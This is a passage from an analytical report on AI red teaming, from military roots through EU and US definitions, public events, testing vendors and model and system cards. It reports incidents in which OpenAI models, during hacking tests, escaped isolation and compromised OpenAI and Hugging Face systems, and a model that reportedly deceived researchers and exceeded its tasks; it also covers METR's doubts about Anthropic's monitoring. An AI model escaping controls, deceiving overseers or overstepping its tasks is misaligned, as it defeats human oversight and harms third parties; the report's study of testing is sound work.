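People who reused a dataset usually accepted its definition of harm. Some said they had little choice of data, while others wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers. One participant removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels, but such challenges were rare. Another found that a dataset listing more than 100 harmful actions mostly restated the same ones. This is a real case of the problem in the worked example, that a large count can include few distinct items.

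Participants found it hard to decide what counted as a success. One pointed out that a model may answer a dangerous question with fictional instructions that would help nobody. Another, who worked abroad, was unsure how to treat prompts about cannabis because the law in his home country was different. One participant thought only a professional could judge an answer about poison gas. Yet none of the 22 had worked with an expert from outside computer science specifically on red teaming, although OpenAI had recruited chemists and lawyers for it.

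The same participant said that red teaming of language models appeared with ChatGPT, at the end of 2022. By then, Anthropic had published its study, the proposal to bring red teaming to AI was two years old, and most of the changes described so far had already happened.

### Did the practice narrow?

The table sets out the answers to the five questions at each stage up to this point.

| Stage | What is examined? | Who does the work? | What counts as a result? | Who receives it? | What follows? |
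|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army school | One's own plans and assumptions | Trained officers and officials | A doubtful assumption or neglected alternative | Planners and commanders | A better plan, if they accept the challenge |
| Cybersecurity | Networks, buildings and staff | Specialists who imitate intruders | A way in | The organization under attack | Repairs and better detection |
| 2020 proposal | AI systems and the organizations around them | In-house teams and a shared profession | An unforeseen risk | The developer and, in part, its peers | Repairs and more credible safety claims |
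| Anthropic, 2022 | A chatbot's replies | Crowdworkers | A reply the worker considers harmful | Researchers, then anyone who downloads the data | Further training of the model |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | A model with and without safeguards | Outside experts and staff | A dangerous reply or ability | OpenAI and, in summary, the public | Safeguards, policies and more tests |
| Dataset research | Answers to a set of prompts | Mostly computer scientists, with automated evaluators | A success rate | Other researchers | Comparisons, and sometimes repairs |

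*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that AI developers have lost red teaming's original purpose. On this view, red teaming should question a project before anyone builds it, starting with whether the problem needs AI, and should continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. Companies that attack only a finished model will miss failures caused by its users, its surroundings or the organization's decisions.

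The table supports much of this criticism. The second column no longer lists plans or organizations after 2020, and nobody in the last three rows has the job of asking whether the developer should build the model. The historical part of the argument is less convincing, because military red teams never had a single purpose and cybersecurity teams attacked systems that already existed. Laboratories may badly need criticism of their own plans, but red teaming had not always included it.

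Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's crowdworker study, the GPT-4 tests and the public event at DEF CON, and found that the exercises varied widely in aims and methods. The organizers of three published examples of harmful output, but only Anthropic released the full set of attacks. The researchers accept that companies may use red teaming well in private. They object when companies and officials offer such a vague activity as the answer to every safety concern, which they think verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

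Defenders of narrow tests argue that people can repeat them. An expert's challenge to a business plan may be more valuable than a success rate, but it cannot show whether this month's model is safer than last month's. OpenAI justified its automated tests of GPT-4 this way, and some of the dataset users Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed gave a similar reason.

Evidence from Wan and colleagues partly supports this defence. All eight evaluators rated one of two attack methods far more successful than the other, but they gave conflicting results on the small difference between the two Llama models. A repeated test can therefore reveal a large change even with an imperfect evaluator. To track small changes, researchers must keep the prompts, evaluator and cutoff the same, and check some of the labels by hand.

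A fixed test still can't find a flaw that none of its prompts trigger. If many researchers borrow the same prompts and definitions, they will also share the same gaps, which is close to the concern raised in the 2020 footnote. OpenAI's system card presents automated tests as a complement to expert probing. That is a sensible division of labour, in which people look for new kinds of failure and software checks whether known ones return. It becomes a problem when a laboratory or a reader treats the software's score as the result of the whole red-teaming exercise.

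### Red teaming and release decisions in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was also using "red teaming" for attacks on its own infrastructure. The change followed a serious failure, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes. During internal tests of hacking ability, in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

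In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen and red-team its research environments and to extend its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

The answers to the five questions had changed again. OpenAI was now testing the barriers around a model, including the isolated environments in which it runs code and the networks it might reach. It did the work itself, and was investing in automated tests in which its own models would continuously simulate attacks. A result would presumably be a way through a barrier. It would matter first to the security and research teams, who were deciding which paused work could safely restart. This kind of red teaming is closer to the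 National Security Agency's exercises of the 1980s than to Anthropic's crowdworker study, except that the intruder may be the laboratory's own model.

The red teaming accompanied this pause but did not cause it. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework, the policy that defines which abilities it considers dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. The delay was short, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

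On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing. OpenAI had responded differently to worrying findings about GPT-4, adding new safeguards and then launching the model.

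OpenAI also wants evidence of safety well before a launch decision. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

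These decisions show that safety tests can now stop a release at one major laboratory. "Internal testing" may cover several kinds of work, so it is unclear whether red teaming was responsible.

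## Red teaming in law, public events and the testing market

When a laboratory tests its own model, the people who read the results usually know how the testers got them. Regulators and customers know much less, and may see only the term "red teaming" in a law, report or contract. How the term is defined then affects who has to test and what work satisfies the requirement.

### Three official definitions

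The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* in its online security glossary as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization. The group shows what a successful attack would do and which defences work. NIST took this definition from a 2022 glossary for national security systems.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a broader definition for AI red-teaming: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, says that dedicated red teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this work, which leaves room for other testers and methods.

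*Article 55* of the EU AI Act takes a third approach. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (capabilities that could cause large-scale harm) to evaluate those models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The article does not mention red teaming or define adversarial testing.

| | NIST's "red team" | Executive Order 14110 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
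| What does it describe? | A group of people | A testing effort | A legal duty |
| What do they test? | An organization's security | An AI system | A general-purpose model |
| Must testers act as an adversary? | Yes | No, though they usually do | The testing must be "adversarial" |
| Under what conditions? | In the organization's working environment | Often in a controlled environment, with the developer's help | With standardised, state-of-the-art methods |
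| What are they looking for? | Successful attacks and effective defences | Flaws, including harmful or discriminatory output | Systemic risks |
| What is the purpose? | Better defence | Finding the flaws | Reducing the risks |

A tester who asks a chatbot the same mortgage question under different names, and finds that some names get worse advice, is red teaming under the order's definition. The security definition would exclude this test because the tester is not imitating an attacker. Article 55 would probably not require it either, unless the bias were serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

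The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, called the order's version of red teaming an "umbrella term" for potentially many kinds of tests. It warned against confusing red teaming with penetration testing, automated scans or bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. These methods find different things, so one can't replace another.

The definition also matters for testers' legal protection. US law gives some protection to people who look for security flaws in good faith, including an exemption from copyright rules. The center was unsure whether this covers someone who coaxes a chatbot into discriminatory answers, and it urged agencies to extend the protection if necessary.

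### How the order's definition outlived the order

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) had already copied the first sentence of the order's definition into the glossary of *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a NIST guide that the order had commissioned, and cited the order as the source.

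They left out the second sentence, which covered adversarial methods and gave examples of harmful output. The remaining definition is even broader than the original, since almost any organized search for flaws would fit it. The guide itself, however, covers only cybersecurity.

NIST's online glossary then took the sentence from the guide. Its entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, still online in 2026, cites only the guide, so readers can't tell from it that the wording came from a revoked order. The glossary now defines a red team as a group that must imitate an adversary, but its definition of AI red-teaming doesn't require this.

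The US military's Chief Digital and AI Office still cites the order directly. Its list of AI terms calls red teaming an "evolving term" for any of several exercises that look for vulnerabilities or bugs. Researchers can use these citations to trace the definition from one document to the next, instead of guessing at a link from similar wording and dates.

The order's definition survived after its duties ended. Developers of the most powerful models no longer had to report red-team results to the federal government, and Congress had not restored that duty by early December 2026. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their approach to catastrophic risk but does not require red teaming.

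### What authorities ask for in late 2026

The EU moved in the other direction. Article 55 took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

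A voluntary code of practice explains how a company can meet the duty. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might still shape expectations elsewhere.

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) use "red-teaming" in two senses. They first list it as one way to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. In an appendix on security, they ask for "frequent red-teaming" to check who can get into a company's networks and buildings. A company could therefore do a lot of red teaming in one sense and none in the other.

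The code also sets conditions for model evaluations that are missing from both American definitions:

- Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A doctorate or three years of relevant work would indicate this.
- They need enough time, and 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.
- Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour nobody expected.
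- The AI Office gets the results before the model goes on the market, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The samples let the AI Office examine some of the individual results that a success rate summarizes. Five samples are very few, and although the Office can ask for more, it has to recognize when it needs them.

The code's rules on outside testers changed during drafting. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, accepts "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the first draft went further and called for enough independent expert testing before release. By the third draft, compulsory outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure, and interface, a European think tank that supported it, described growing opposition from industry.

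The final text keeps the requirement but allows two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception avoids repeated work on minor updates, though it depends on the company's own comparison of the two models.

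Samwald and colleagues want companies to give suitable outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies that sign the code also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days. For a selected group of testers, this addresses the kind of legal worry the Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised in the United States.

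Other governments have relied more on cooperation or on specifying what tests should contain. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested leading models by agreement with their developers. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a voluntary guide to red-teaming methods in September 2024. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, and a 2024 technical standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Compliance with such a standard is easy to check, but companies also know in advance what kind of failure the authorities care about.

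### The public as testers

The organizers of the DEF CON exercise in August 2023 counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with models from eight companies. The 21 tasks ranged from extracting hidden information to producing misinformation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the exercise covered discriminatory answers, harmful advice, abusive language and wrong calculations. A wrong calculation can hurt a user with no hostile intentions, so the event already went beyond the security definition of red teaming.

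The executive order adopted a similarly broad definition two months later. The White House had endorsed the event, but this does not prove that the event influenced the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had used the term broadly before both the event and the order.

The participating companies received the results, and the organizers published their own analysis in 2024. No public account appears to link a failure that a volunteer found to a later change in a model, although companies may have made such changes privately.

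*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. The researchers found that most exercises had four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, usually by typing prompts, and analyse the evidence to fix the system and test later ones.

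Singh and colleagues ask whether the public in these exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". At DEF CON the public could have been both. Volunteers supplied unpaid work and thousands of examples that companies could use, and other users became safer if the companies fixed the problems they found. When companies keep the examples but change nothing, the public is only a resource.

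Participants in the events evaluate systems that companies have already built and have no say in systems still under development. A volunteer can report that a chatbot gives bad advice about benefits claims but cannot ask whether a benefits office should use one. Singh and colleagues would extend red teaming to the organization that builds a model and the society that uses it, which would bring it closer to the older military exercises.

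They also credit the events with teaching people how AI systems fail, which is a reasonable purpose even if the tests find nothing new. An educational event succeeds if participants leave better able to spot a false answer, whereas a safety test succeeds if somebody repairs the model.

Later exercises recruited people who knew the community an answer was meant for, rather than experts in its subject like OpenAI's chemists and lawyers. In late 2024 Singapore's media regulator had participants from nine Asian countries, many of them specialists in language and culture, look for regional stereotypes in chatbots' answers. Work with faith leaders in 2026 widened the idea of an expert again, because a priest or an imam may know little about language models but can recognise advice that would mislead or hurt a congregation.

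### What vendors sell

Companies that cannot or do not want to run their own tests can buy them. The main products differ in how long the work lasts and what the customer receives.

| Product | What the customer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-off test | People attack one version of a system for days or weeks, then report the flaws | The report ages as soon as the system changes |
| Subscription | Regular tests, or continuing access to a pool of testers | The vendor depends on the customer to renew |
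| Automated scan | Software sends many stored or generated attacks and scores the replies | It misses failures that its attacks do not trigger |
| Compliance report | Test results arranged under the clauses of a law or standard | It can prove that a test took place without proving that the test was any good |

Vendors often combine these products, and the law helps them do so. HackerOne is a company that connects businesses with outside security testers. Its guide to the EU code, *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, lists frequent red teaming, outside reports of vulnerabilities and bug bounties as requirements, then advertises a service for each.

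The guide describes the company's red teaming as a way to uncover "model weaknesses". In the code, the phrase "frequent red-teaming" appears in the appendix on networks and physical access. The code calls for model evaluations elsewhere, so a customer may well need the service, but the guide applies "frequent" to a different kind of test from the one Samwald and colleagues meant. A buyer who relied on the guide could have its chatbot tested regularly without checking the security of the building that houses its servers.

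Larger companies have been buying specialist testing firms. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in 2024. The following year Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI. These buyers already sold network or computer security, and could now offer AI tests to the same customers. The tests may reach more organizations, but customers may not examine them closely when they come as part of a package.

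In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software helps developers test AI applications. Developers can use such software on models from OpenAI and its competitors, so OpenAI would be selling tests of both its own products and its competitors'. OpenAI has good reasons to want better testing tools, and ownership alone does not make a tool biased, but customers who want independent evidence would need to check the results another way.

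### Testing under pressure in China

Interviews reveal more than advertisements about what happens after a customer buys a test. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people, and the outsourced testers among them saw themselves as stand-ins for hackers. But an outside risk management specialist who tested a chatbot developed by the Chinese government compared the work to content moderation done in advance. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them.

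Both kinds of tester try to make a system fail, but a security tester reports a way into it, while the risk specialist reports a forbidden word. Like the social media team that watched for assigned keywords, the specialist would miss a dangerous answer that avoids every listed term.

Ren and colleagues group the obstacles to useful testing under three headings. One is "resistance", which arises because red teaming comes late. Eleven participants said it began after developers had built the software, and four placed it just before release. By then a serious finding may force expensive changes. One outsourced tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. The weather-software tester whose managers stopped his attacks described something similar, but both testers mentioned weather alerts, so they may have worked on the same project.

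The second obstacle, which the researchers call "mediocracy", is the habit of doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online shopping company said her company aimed to be the second least compliant, because the safest company would lose customers and the least compliant would attract attention. In such a market, other companies have little reason to improve if the regulator punishes only the worst offender.

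"Inertia" comes from familiarity. A researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it in ways those colleagues expect. Outside testers might avoid this, but experts have habits of their own. For example, psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot supplied standard questionnaires, but users became impatient or confused when a machine asked the questions.

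Testers also had little power inside their organizations. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Participants reported little or no formal psychological support. These conditions affect both the workers and the quality of the evidence, because an intern can't easily insist that a product should not launch.

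The sample is small and young, with only two women, and the researchers recruited partly through participants' contacts. It cannot show how often Chinese companies suppress findings or how they compare with companies elsewhere. But late testing, dependence on the customer and pressure to launch are not unique to China, so researchers could look for the same obstacles in other countries.

### Security theater or paid-for scrutiny

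Feffer and colleagues' charge of "security theater" fits some of this evidence well. The engineer whose company aimed for second-worst compliance described tests that exist mainly to keep a regulator away. Ordering a red team to stop a successful attack is worse, because the customer can still truthfully say that a red team tested the product.

The opposing argument is that many of these tests would not happen without outside pressure. One tester in China worked on a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup. Early results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, which put the company under a lot of pressure. Apple's standard gave the results consequences that the red team could not have imposed by itself.

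A simple calculation shows how a fine could create similar pressure. Take a company with a global turnover of €10 billion, whose largest possible fine under the EU rules is 3%, or €300 million. An outside evaluation that costs €2 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that fine by two-thirds of a percentage point:

*€2 million ÷ €300 million ≈ 0.67%*

The cost of the test is a made-up figure, but the fine is so much larger that even an expensive test could be worth buying. Industry opposition to compulsory outside assessment also suggests that some companies would have bought less of it voluntarily.

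The same calculation explains why testing can become theatre. The company gains from whatever lowers its chance of a fine, whether or not it lowers the chance of harm. If the regulator can tell a demanding test from an easy one, the same tests lower both. If it can't, the company is better off buying a cheap compliance report. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They will have to choose carefully which tests to examine in depth.

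The EU code is meant to connect test results to decisions. Companies that sign it may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and they must explain to the AI Office why they think so. But each company writes its own criteria of acceptable risk and is the first to apply them. The code is still much stronger on paper than the definition that remains in NIST's glossary, which gives nobody a duty to act on a finding. Its practical effect depends on whether the AI Office challenges weak criteria and poor tests, and the office has had enforcement powers for only four months.

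## From model cards to system cards and legal documentation

People outside a laboratory usually know its safety tests only from documents, so the format of those documents affects what they can learn. The model card began as a page or two about one trained model. By 2026 some developers were publishing hundreds of pages with a release, and laws in Europe and California required parts of this reporting.

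### The original proposal

Before model cards, people who wanted to use someone else's model often knew little about it beyond its accuracy on a whole test set. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues argued in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that such averages can hide serious failures. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She then worked with others to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The nine researchers, eight of them at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019.

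An invented example shows how an average can hide this. A face detector makes 50 errors on 1,000 photos, an error rate of 5%. It makes 18 of those errors on 900 photos of lighter-skinned people, a rate of 2%, and the other 32 on the remaining 100 photos, a rate of 32%. A buyer who sees only the average would not know that the rates differ.

Above all, the proposal called for developers to report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. To explain why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for factory jobs were all men.

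The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are whatever might change the model's performance, such as a person's age, the type of camera or the lighting. A developer has to know what the model is for to choose these factors, so the results by group depend on the intended use section.

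Mitchell and colleagues wrote two cards as examples. The first describes a smile-detection model, which they tested on photos of celebrities, breaking down the results by gender and age. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups. The card has no results by race or skin type, which the researchers list among its caveats, so it meets the central demand only partly.

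The second card compares two versions of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one treated them more evenly. Some users had already run into the fault. The researchers suggest that writing a card for every release might help a team find such problems earlier.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes cards meant for many kinds of readers, including policymakers and people harmed by a model, who might use the information to seek a remedy. It acknowledges that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommends outside audits and "adversarial testing" as additional checks. Documentation was therefore connected from the start to what others would call red teaming.

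### A front page for every project

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) links the format's popularity among practitioners to Hugging Face. The platform displays each project's README, the text file that introduces the project, under the heading "Model Card", whatever the file contains.

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) looked at whether calling a document a model card affected what people wrote in it. They checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document explains when not to use the model. The cards on Hugging Face contained about as much of this information as READMEs elsewhere that never mentioned model cards. Cards from companies and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves covered more of it, though these groups may already have cared more about documentation.

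Some cards were very good, but others offered almost no information. Nvidia warns in its card for a model that detects people that the model may miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or photographed in the dark. Another company wrote in its ethics section only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Fewer than 10% of the documents explained how developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave any measurement of one.

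*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, used software to analyse all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only about 43% of the platform's models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many cards had each section.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
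| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Cards that included an evaluation usually gave one figure for the whole test set, the kind of average that Mitchell and colleagues had warned about. A filled-in section is also weak evidence that a card's writers were concerned about its topic. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 contained standard text from two automatic model-building tools.

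Results depend heavily on how researchers sample and count. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found a section on ethical considerations in one of 378 randomly chosen cards (0.3%). Bhat and colleagues found some discussion of ethics in 35% of the documents they examined, but they counted a mention anywhere in the text, and more than a third of their sample came from companies and volunteers who had adopted the format.

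Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to see whether better cards change how people use models. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes. The team uploaded them in two batches a week apart and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models without new cards, because downloads might have changed anyway. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

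*effect of the cards = change for models with new cards − change for models without them*

Downloads rose by 2.2% in the first batch (26 models) and by 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch (16 models), downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second upload, and the comparison models were available over the same holiday. The batches were too small to settle whether adding cards increases downloads.

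Downloads are also an odd measure of a model card's success, because cards are meant to keep people from using unsuitable models, and an accurate one should sometimes discourage a download.

By 2025 cards were more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found cards for 67% of them. The median card had 2,073 characters, or about 240 words. Many of the models are adaptations of earlier "parent" models, and on average the parent's card was about twice as long as the adapted model's. About 30% of the adapted models' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

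The rise from 43% to 67% therefore reflects an increase in the number of cards more than an increase in documentation. For most of these projects, the card had become a front page that told developers what the model does and how to run it. Whoever uploaded the model wrote the card, or their software generated it. Short cards may be enough for those developers, but they don't help someone who wants to know which people the model works poorly for.

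### Cards written by software

Google released a free tool for producing model cards in July 2020. Fang and Miao (2020) presented it in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* as useful both to a model's users and to the developers who must decide whether the model suits them. Bhat and colleagues later searched GitHub for projects that had used the toolkit to publish a card and found only one.

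Language models make automation much easier because they can work from files a project already has. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 Hugging Face models from their technical files and associated papers, and compared these with the human-written cards. About 54% of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The language model did worst on sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

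The sample favoured the software because Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular models and kept only those with long, detailed cards in English. They also found that the generated cards depended most on the associated research paper, which many ordinary projects lack. A program can only summarize what somebody has already written down. If nobody tested a model on older men, a generated card cannot report how well it works for them, and a polished page may make the gap harder to notice.

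Language models can also assess cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used votes from three of them to score how fully developers had documented 50 models, at a total cost of under $3. In a separate sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and documents from five leading developers, the paper found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Software that can handle this variety could make cards easier to compare. But if developers write cards with one language model and auditors score them with another, a high score may show only that the text covers the expected subjects.

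### The release dossier

The laboratories with the most capable models instead expanded the format into very long documents, usually called "system cards". *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Meta, where researchers argued that risk arises in the whole product and not only in the model inside it. Meta has published 22 system cards written for general readers, most of them about how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people.

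The term "system card" has changed meaning. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview opens by describing its subject as "a large language model", not a product. Google calls its equivalent documents model cards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of a later Anthropic release, uses both terms for the same document. The distinction between a model and a system still has some use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra classifiers that screen what it does, so a description of the model alone would not tell a customer how the two products differ.

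Anthropic's cards show how much the contents have changed. In its 2023 *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic promised a model card with every future release. It described the cards much as Mitchell and colleagues had, as information about a model's purpose, limitations, training data and performance.

Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), written for software testers, contrasts six pages of documentation for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 with more than 200 for Mythos Preview. This comparison exaggerates the growth because the six pages, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, only updated an existing card. A fairer starting point is Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), which has about 40 pages.

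| | Claude 3, March 2024 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 40 pages | More than 200 pages |
| Dangerous capabilities | One section on biology, hacking and whether the model could copy itself | Tests under two company policies, with further tests of hacking ability |
| Alignment | Tests of refusals and factual accuracy, but no separate assessment | A "wide-ranging alignment assessment" |
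| The model's own welfare | No assessment | A separate assessment |

An alignment assessment looks for signs that a model deceives people or pursues aims its developer did not intend. Tests of dangerous capabilities appeared in the cards earlier, and Anthropic was already reporting them in 2024. The 2019 proposal covers neither subject. It was written with models that label a photo or score a comment in mind. Other organizations also contribute more to the cards now. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

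Results by group now take up a smaller share of these documents. In the Claude 3 card, Anthropic reported whether the model's decisions in 70 hypothetical situations changed with a person's race, gender or age, and gave results from a standard test of stereotypes. In the summary of the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic covered bias in the same sentence as its usage policy and user wellbeing, and reported that the model performs much like earlier ones. Bias was once central to the format and is now clearly a minor part of it, although a summary is only a rough guide to a long document, and a section can keep its length while the rest of the document grows.

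The same priorities appear elsewhere. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics and found that developers wrote mainly about capability and reliability and neglected fairness. Mamirov and colleagues assign 20% of their transparency score to critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and 3% to fairness and bias.

One reason for the change is that a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use. A bank that screens loan applications can work out which groups to compare, but a laboratory whose model may write code, tutor children or summarize medical notes would need different comparisons for each use. The discrimination tests in the Claude 3 card also differ from the smile detector's results because they show how the model treats people described in a prompt, but not whether it works equally well for everyone who types one,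 for example in different dialects.

The document's purpose changed along with its contents. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to publish a model card after they had decided that a model's benefits outweighed its risks. A system card now sets out much of the evidence for that decision, so outsiders can dispute the decision.

Few people will read all of a system card. Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, says in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* that the June 2026 card is 319 pages long and admits to skipping parts. Most readers probably depend on such reviewers or on the developer's own summary. The text can also change after release. Anthropic corrected several figures that named the wrong model two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for those models. It listed the corrections at the front, which is good practice, but anyone who cites a system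 card still needs to record which version they read.

### Outsiders review the risk report

By September 2026, readers needed more than one document to follow Anthropic's reasoning. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low". It said recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report, a separate assessment of the dangers its models pose.

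METR, a non-profit evaluation group that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4, then reviewed the Risk Report. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, METR agreed that the risk had probably been low in July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

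The reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the next model may not be safe. Someone who read only the two organizations' conclusions would have seen agreement and missed the reasons behind it.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the published version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public text could not have reached the same judgement.

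In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR concluded that the August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

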